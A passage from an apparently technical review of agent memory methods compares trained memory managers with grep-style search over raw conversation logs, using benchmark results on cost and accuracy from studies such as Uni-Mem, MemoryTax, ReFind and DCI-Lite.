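LoCoMo labels the messages that support each answer, and Uni-Mem uses these labels in training. Suppose an answer depends on message 40 and the system gets it wrong. The software then bypasses the search and gives the answering model all surviving records from message 40. If the model can now answer, the stored records were adequate, and the software attributes the error to the search. If it still cannot, the software attributes the error to how the records were written and doesn't count the search attempt. When a later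 message led the manager to change or delete the record, the software also assigns credit to that decision.

Training alternates between writing and searching, so only one varies within a group of attempts. The table gives the judge's scores on seven LoCoMo conversations that were not used in training. GPT-OSS-120B answered the questions in every condition.

| Reinforcement learning | Without imitation first (%) | After imitating GPT-5.4 (%) |
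|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 77.0 | 84.0 |
| Uni-Mem's full method | 81.0 | 88.8 |

Ordinary GRPO added less than half a point, so the credit problem was a serious obstacle here. Solving it added four to five points, and imitation added about seven, which fits the pattern in Memory-R1. Better writing to the memory store contributed more than better searching of it. The trained manager's store scored 84.8% with the untrained manager's search, while the untrained manager's store scored 81.1% with the trained search.

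A larger model can do nearly as well without training. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% as the manager in the same software. Training may therefore be useful mainly because it lets a 4-billion-parameter model do the work of one almost seven times as large. Model size matters here because the manager handles every message. Uni-Mem processes at most two messages at a time and must search before it writes. A 500-message conversation would take about 750 model calls if every pair needed one search, one write and one call to finish.

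The paper also lists A-Mem at 40.8% and Mem0 at 53.3%, but these scores come from earlier work with a different answering model and judge prompt. The judge prompt alone can change a score substantially. Memory-R2, the successor to Memory-R1, had a published score of 87.1% with GPT-OSS-120B as the answering model, but 77.9% when Xia and colleagues graded it with their own prompt. The comparison doesn't include a full-context score. In the March study of Mem0's costs, GPT-OSS-120B scored 81.7% on LoCoMo with the whole conversation in its prompt. Uni-Mem may well do better, but the two studies used different judges.

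### The price of training

The amount of labelled data is often small, but generating and scoring many attempts takes a lot of computing.

| System | Models trained | Data for reinforcement learning | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1 | 3 to 14 billion parameters | 152 questions | 4 H100 GPUs, or 8 for the largest model |
| Mem-α | 4 billion | 562 histories | 32 H100s for three days |
| Memory-as-Action | 7 and 14 billion | 10,240 tasks | H100s |
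| UMA | 4 billion | Documents, conversations and labelling tasks | 32 H200 GPUs |
| Uni-Mem | 4 billion | 2 conversations | 8 Ascend 910B processors, plus a second machine for the answering and judging models |

Training Mem-α took 2,304 GPU-hours, or about $4,600 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. If the trained writer saved one cent per history compared with an untrained one, it would have to process about 460,000 histories to recover that cost. A large chat service could reach that number quickly, but a company with a few hundred users probably never would.

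Each update in UMA's training needs 160 writing sessions and 320 answering sessions for a history of ten chunks with 20 questions, and each session can involve several model calls. Several of these systems also need a teacher model to produce examples for imitation. MemPO, for example, started from about 10,000 attempts by GPT-4.1.

Memory-as-Action and MemPO also require access to the weights of the agent's own model, which users of closed models usually lack. Mem-α and Uni-Mem avoid this requirement by training a small open model to manage the store and having a different model answer. Xia and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as the answering model in training and GPT-OSS-120B in the tests, so a trained manager can work with an answering model that was not used in its training.

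### Beyond the training tasks

Some of what the models learn transfers to longer or different tasks. Memory-as-Action was trained on tasks with at most three questions and still helped on tasks with eight. MemPO was trained on a local copy of Wikipedia and scored slightly higher with live web search. Mem-α handled histories more than ten times as long as those it was trained on.

A team cannot safely assume that a trained memory writer will suit its own conversations. Memory-R1 was trained only on LoCoMo. On a shortened version of LongMemEval, its GRPO version raised the judge's score for Qwen2.5-7B from 53.2% to 57.8%, but its PPO version lowered it to 47.4%. In the UMA paper's test on ConvoMem, a conversation benchmark that neither UMA nor Mem-α had trained on, Mem-α scored 7.1%, compared with 51.1% for raw text search and 87.1% for UMA, though a setup problem could explain a score that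 low.

Nearly all of these tests also end in a short factual answer or a label that software can check. A coding agent can be trained with software test results as the reward, but it may take months to see whether a personal assistant should have saved a remark about a user's health, and until then there is no reward to train it on.

### After the task ends

A trained agent keeps its skill at managing context from one session to the next, because that skill is in its weights, but it doesn't keep the facts from a particular task. With Memory-as-Action or MemPO, the notes and summaries exist only in the prompt, so they are lost when the session ends unless other software saves them.

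Saving the last note would preserve some of the work, but the agent wrote that note to finish one task. An agent comparing two hotels might delete a search result about a museum's opening hours because it doesn't affect the choice. If the user asks about the museum the next day, the saved note won't help. The software could keep the complete record outside the prompt, which would take little storage, but the agent would then need a way to search it.

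## Letting the agent search its raw history

An agent can keep its complete history in ordinary files and search it with the tools coding agents already use on source code. The software that runs the agent, often called the harness, appends every message, tool call and result to a log. To answer a question, the model searches the log with a program such as grep, which prints every line that matches a pattern, and then reads the parts it needs. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that this remains practical with logs of more than 100,000 lines.

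Storing the raw history in a log takes no LLM calls and doesn't require guessing which details will matter later. All the work of finding relevant details happens when the agent reads the log. Unlike in the earlier comparisons, which used fixed searches over raw passages, the model chooses the search terms, looks at the results and can search again.

### A first search and a second

One LoCoMo question asks what kind of painting Caroline shared with Melanie on 13 October 2023. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) put this question to Pi, a coding agent that had the whole conversation in one file. The last row below is Pi's actual answer, and the steps before it illustrate how Pi could have reached it.

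| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "13 October" | The line with the date of one session |
| 2 | Read the messages after that line | Melanie shares two paintings, a sunset and an abstract piece |
| 3 | Search the same session for pictures from Caroline | Caroline shares a drawing |
| 4 | Answer | Caroline shared a drawing, and the paintings were Melanie's |

An agent that stopped after step 2 might have wrongly named the abstract painting. LoCoMo's answer key contains the same error, so the judge marked Pi's answer wrong.

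In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated searching adds. Their system, ReFind, lets the model run BM25 searches over unmodified chat messages. Each hit comes with the two turns before it and the two after. The model can limit a search by date, and later searches skip sessions it has already seen. ReFind needs about 2.5 searches and five LLM calls per question.

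With GPT-5-mini on LongMemEval histories of about 115,000 tokens, ReFind answered 93.2% of questions correctly, compared with 84.7% when it could search only once. On histories of about 500,000 tokens, the scores were 89.3% and 68.9%. These sets had only 50 and 15 questions, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The design of the search tool also mattered. With a plain BM25 tool that lacked the neighbouring turns and other aids, the model scored 78.7% on the shorter histories, even though it could search repeatedly.

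### A log beside a summary

During a long task, an agent also needs a short account of its progress. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) introduced GrepMem, which keeps both a summary and a log. After the first compaction, the model can search the log, which still holds everything the summary left out. The search tool returns either the matching lines or a count of them.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with a 32,768-token context window to use several methods, including a MemGPT-style store. The inputs in the first two rows ranged from 33,000 to 968,000 tokens.

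| Task | Summary only (% correct) | MemGPT-style | GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall exact values from records | 13.9 | 99.9 | 97.4 |
| Find and count entries in service logs | 6.6 | 50.0 | 95.3 |
| Research three questions in one session | 38.1 | 39.9 | 46.9 |
| Answer questions about an agent's past run | 45.2 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

A summary cannot hold thousands of exact values, but a search for the right key finds the needed value immediately. Many questions in the last row concern causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. In that row, GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens as the summary and scored less than one point higher.

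On the research task, the best version of GrepMem beat the best version of the summary method by only 1.7 points. GrepMem's lead over the trained summary method is larger because training lowered that method's score from 45.2% to 38.1%.

### Notes that the model writes in files

Some agents keep files of the model's own notes instead of the raw record. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder called /memories in which Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete files. Claude requests each operation, and the customer's application carries it out. In the documentation's example, a user asks for help with a support ticket. Claude lists the folder, sees one file on customer service and another on refunds, and opens the customer service file.

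Anthropic's software automatically instructs the agent to check the folder before doing anything else and to record its progress, because the context might be reset at any moment. For software projects that run over several sessions, Anthropic recommends keeping a progress log and a checklist of features, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

As in Letta, the agent's model controls both reading and writing, but it still has to choose in advance what to save, and its edits can erase older facts. The tool has no search command and shows only part of any file longer than 16,000 characters unless Claude specifies which lines to view, so it suits short notes better than months of raw conversation. The developer has to limit file sizes, remove stale files and block requests for files outside the folder.

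An agent can use both kinds of file, with notes for its plans and a log for details that the notes omit.

### Recursive language models

Grep works poorly for questions that depend on the meaning of nearly every record. If a user asks which month had the most complaints about delivery, a search for "delivery" would miss a complaint such as "my parcel never came".

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the whole prompt as a variable in a running Python session. The model initially sees little more than the text's length and opening, and writes code to inspect the rest. That code can call a language model on any slice of the text, including inside a loop. For the delivery question, the code could send 100 messages at a time to a smaller model, collect a label for each message, and count the labels by month.

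The table compares three ways of using GPT-5. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent that received the text as a file.

| Task | Whole text in the prompt | OpenCode | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find facts in 6 to 11 million tokens of documents | 0 (did not fit) | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Label and count most lines of a 131,000-token text | 44.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Find matching pairs of entries in a 32,000-token text | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

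OpenCode did just as well at finding a few facts. The calls on slices helped most when the answer depended on many pairs of entries. They also make the cost less predictable, because a few runs that go poorly can make many calls. On the counting task, the recursive model cost $0.43 on average, compared with $0.14 for a single prompt.

The call that processes a slice can start further recursive calls. With GPT-5, this raised the score on the pairs task to 76.0. However, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion caused redundant calls and long delays.

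### MemoryTax: seven methods on one conversation

Peng compared searching the conversation history with resending it and with building a memory store from it. The test used one 419-turn LoCoMo conversation and 152 questions about it. Peng tested three models with each of seven methods, including the coding agents Pi, Codex and Claude Code. In each Mem0 and Zep run, the same model wrote the memory store and answered the questions.

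| Method | GPT-4o-mini (% correct) | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 | Total cost with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 74 | 92 | 95 | $17.84 |
| BM25, one search | 74 | 82 | 90 | about $2 |
| Mem0 | 78 | 80 | 95 | about $37 |
| Zep | 43 | 51 | 87 | about $7 |
| Pi | 63 | 91 | 99 | $6.95 |
| Codex | 28 | 88 | 98 | $25.41 |
| Claude Code | 29 | 91 | 97 | $28.41 |

Mem0 beat full context only with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, where it answered about six more questions correctly. With Opus 5.5 the two tied, but building Mem0's store cost $25.88 before any questions were asked. Pi had the highest score in the study and cost less than half as much as full context.

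Mem0's answers were cheaper than full-context ones, so the savings would cover the cost of building its store after 372 questions with GPT-4o-mini, 545 with GPT-6 Luna and 596 with Opus 5.5. In the March study of Mem0, the break-even point was ten questions. In that study, the histories were more than three times as long, Mem0 returned 20 records instead of up to 200, and a cheap model wrote the store.

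Peng also had each model answer from the stores that the other two had written.

| Writer | Mem0, read by GPT-4o-mini | Mem0, read by Opus 5.5 | Zep, read by GPT-4o-mini | Zep, read by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 84 | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 81 | 52 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89 | 95 | 66 | 87 |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Opus 5.5 as the reader of a weak store added 6 points for Mem0 and 2 for Zep. Replacing the writer instead added 11 points for Mem0 and 23 for Zep. Peng concludes that the writer limits how high the score can go, which fits Zep's results well. The reader still matters when the store is good, since Opus 5.5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o-mini on the best Zep store.

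Pi's lead in accuracy comes mostly from extra input. Some turns in the conversation share a photo, and the file that the coding agents searched included captions for these photos. The other methods received only the text of the turns. Of the seven questions that Pi got right and full context got wrong with Opus 5.5, six depended on a turn with a photo. Pi correctly answered all 88 questions that did not depend on a photo, and full context missed one. The study therefore gives no good evidence that searching finds more answers than reading everything.

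The cost comparison is also weak because the full-context prompt puts the question before the history, so the provider cannot reuse the history from its cache. BM25 cost $0.013 per question with the same template, so the history itself probably accounted for at least $0.10 of the $0.117 for full context. If the history had come first and cached input had cost a tenth of the normal price, resending it 152 times would have cost less than $4 in total, which is less than Pi cost. Mem0, at $0.074 per question, would then never have recovered its build cost.

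Pi was cheaper than full context only with Opus 5.5. With GPT-6 Luna, answering all 152 questions cost $0.29 with the full history and about $0.49 with Pi, and accuracy was nearly equal. A team that can accept 92% accuracy instead of 99% could use GPT-6 Luna with the full history for a twenty-fourth of what Pi cost with Opus 5.5.

Peng ran each condition once, so differences of a few questions between conditions could easily change in a second run. The judge was GPT-4o-mini with a lenient prompt. The conversation also fits into every model's context window, and search should be more useful when the history does not fit.

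### A comparison across five kinds of task

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, tested whether methods that work for chat also work elsewhere. Their tasks covered personal conversations, a large document collection, records of agents' past runs, the MemoryAgentBench tests, and interactive tasks such as shopping. They compared eight existing methods with DCI-Lite, a harness that keeps the raw text and lets the model search and read it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, had built DCI-Lite to search documents, not to serve as memory. Most of the tests used Qwen3-32B.

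The table shows four of the methods. The last column is calculated from the published scores and leaves out the interactive tasks.

| Method | LoCoMo (%) | Past runs (%) | HotpotQA, document collection (%) | MemoryAgentBench (%) | Average rank | Rank without interactive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI-Lite | 45.0 | 31.6 | 87.5 | 34.5 | 3.67 | 4.17 |
| Long context | 61.5 | 35.4 | 58.0 | 38.0 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
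| HippoRAG | 58.0 | 20.8 | 83.5 | 39.0 | 4.17 | 4.25 |
| LightMem | 62.0 | 16.8 | 78.5 | 37.0 | 5.11 | 5.75 |

DCI-Lite had the best average rank, but long context ranks first if the interactive tasks are excluded. Chen and colleagues say most methods differed on those tasks by no more than sampling noise. The result is therefore evidence that search is more versatile than most of the memory systems, but weaker evidence that it beats long context.

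The advantage over memory systems is clearest on records of past runs. For example, one question requires finding the step at which an agent left a product page and how many times it had scrolled before that. HippoRAG's graph stores entities and relations but drops the step numbers, so searching it cannot find the answer. In a sample of 60 questions, HippoRAG's store contained enough information to answer 10%. PlugMem, which also keeps the raw record, had enough for 98% but answered only 17 to 25% correctly across the three sets of past runs. Its fixed search returned short notes, and the model could not retrieve the underlying steps.

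DCI-Lite had the lowest LoCoMo score. About 61% of the LoCoMo questions needed information from several messages, compared with 9 to 18% for the document collection and two sets of past runs. The choice of model probably matters too, since Pi with Opus 5.5 scored 99% on one LoCoMo conversation. However, Peng's judge was more lenient.

The costs below are in thousands of LLM tokens per question. They spread the construction cost over the questions asked about each history.

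| Method | LoCoMo | HotpotQA | Past runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | 19.8 | 0.9 | 32.8 |
| DCI-Lite | 10.8 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| HippoRAG, construction | 13.5 | 181.1 | 163.1 |
| HippoRAG, answering | 3.5 | 0.9 | 12.8 |

DCI-Lite used about half as many tokens as long context on LoCoMo and about a quarter as many on past runs. On HotpotQA, long context used only 900 tokens per question, too few to have read the 9,811 passages in the collection, so its low score there is not a fair measure of the method.

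Chen and colleagues estimate that, on past runs, LightMem uses fewer total tokens than DCI-Lite after about two questions per history, and HippoRAG does after about 32. The HippoRAG estimate conflicts with the table, in which HippoRAG uses more tokens than DCI-Lite even after its memory is built.

AutoMEM gives the model an index to search as well as the raw text. This raised the LoCoMo score to 67.3%, but AutoMEM used about 30,000 tokens per question, about 50% more than long context. A version limited to one round of searching scored 63.5% with about 12,400 tokens.

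### Where search fails

Weak models often search badly or not at all. In Peng's test with GPT-4o-mini, Codex opened the conversation file for three-quarters of the questions, and Claude Code almost never did. When they didn't open the file, they answered from the question alone. A simpler tool can help. ReFind, also using GPT-4o-mini, averaged 58.2% on six MemoryAgentBench tasks, compared with 53.2% for HippoRAG 2 and 48.8% for a single BM25 search. Another option is to train a small model to search, as *GrepSeek* (2026) does.

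Stronger models can also fail when the harness makes search results awkward to use. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, tested GPT-5.4 in Codex on 116 LongMemEval questions. It scored 93.1% when grep's results went straight into the prompt and 55.2% when they went into a file that the model had to open. These scores come from single runs and warrant caution, because with the same search method and the full history, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% in one of the paper's experiments and 94.0% in another.

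Grep also finds nothing unless the model guesses words that appear in the record, which would be hard in the earlier timeout example. Embedding search could be a second tool, but replacing BM25 with embeddings or combining the two did not improve ReFind's average score.

The first useful match is hard to find in a very large collection. Li and colleagues, who developed DCI, gave Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 a collection of 100,000 documents and then added irrelevant ones. When the collection reached 200,000 documents, the average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent reached its tool-call limit on 20 of the 100 questions. One user's history is rarely that large, but a company's shared archive could be. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) proposes ranking the files by embedding similarity first, so that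 the text search starts with the most promising ones.

Repeated questions are expensive because the agent searches from scratch each time. At Peng's prices, 1,000 questions about the same conversation would cost about $46 with Pi and Opus 5.5. Zep would cost about $14, including building its store, and a single BM25 search per question would cost about $13. Zep and BM25 were both less accurate than Pi, but BM25 was slightly cheaper and more accurate than Zep, so even heavy use would not justify building the Zep store in this case.

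Searching also keeps the user waiting, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. If an LLM call takes two seconds, ReFind's five calls take ten. Harder searches can take much longer. *GrepSeek* puts DCI with strong models at up to an hour per question, which might be acceptable for a research report but not for a customer in a chat.
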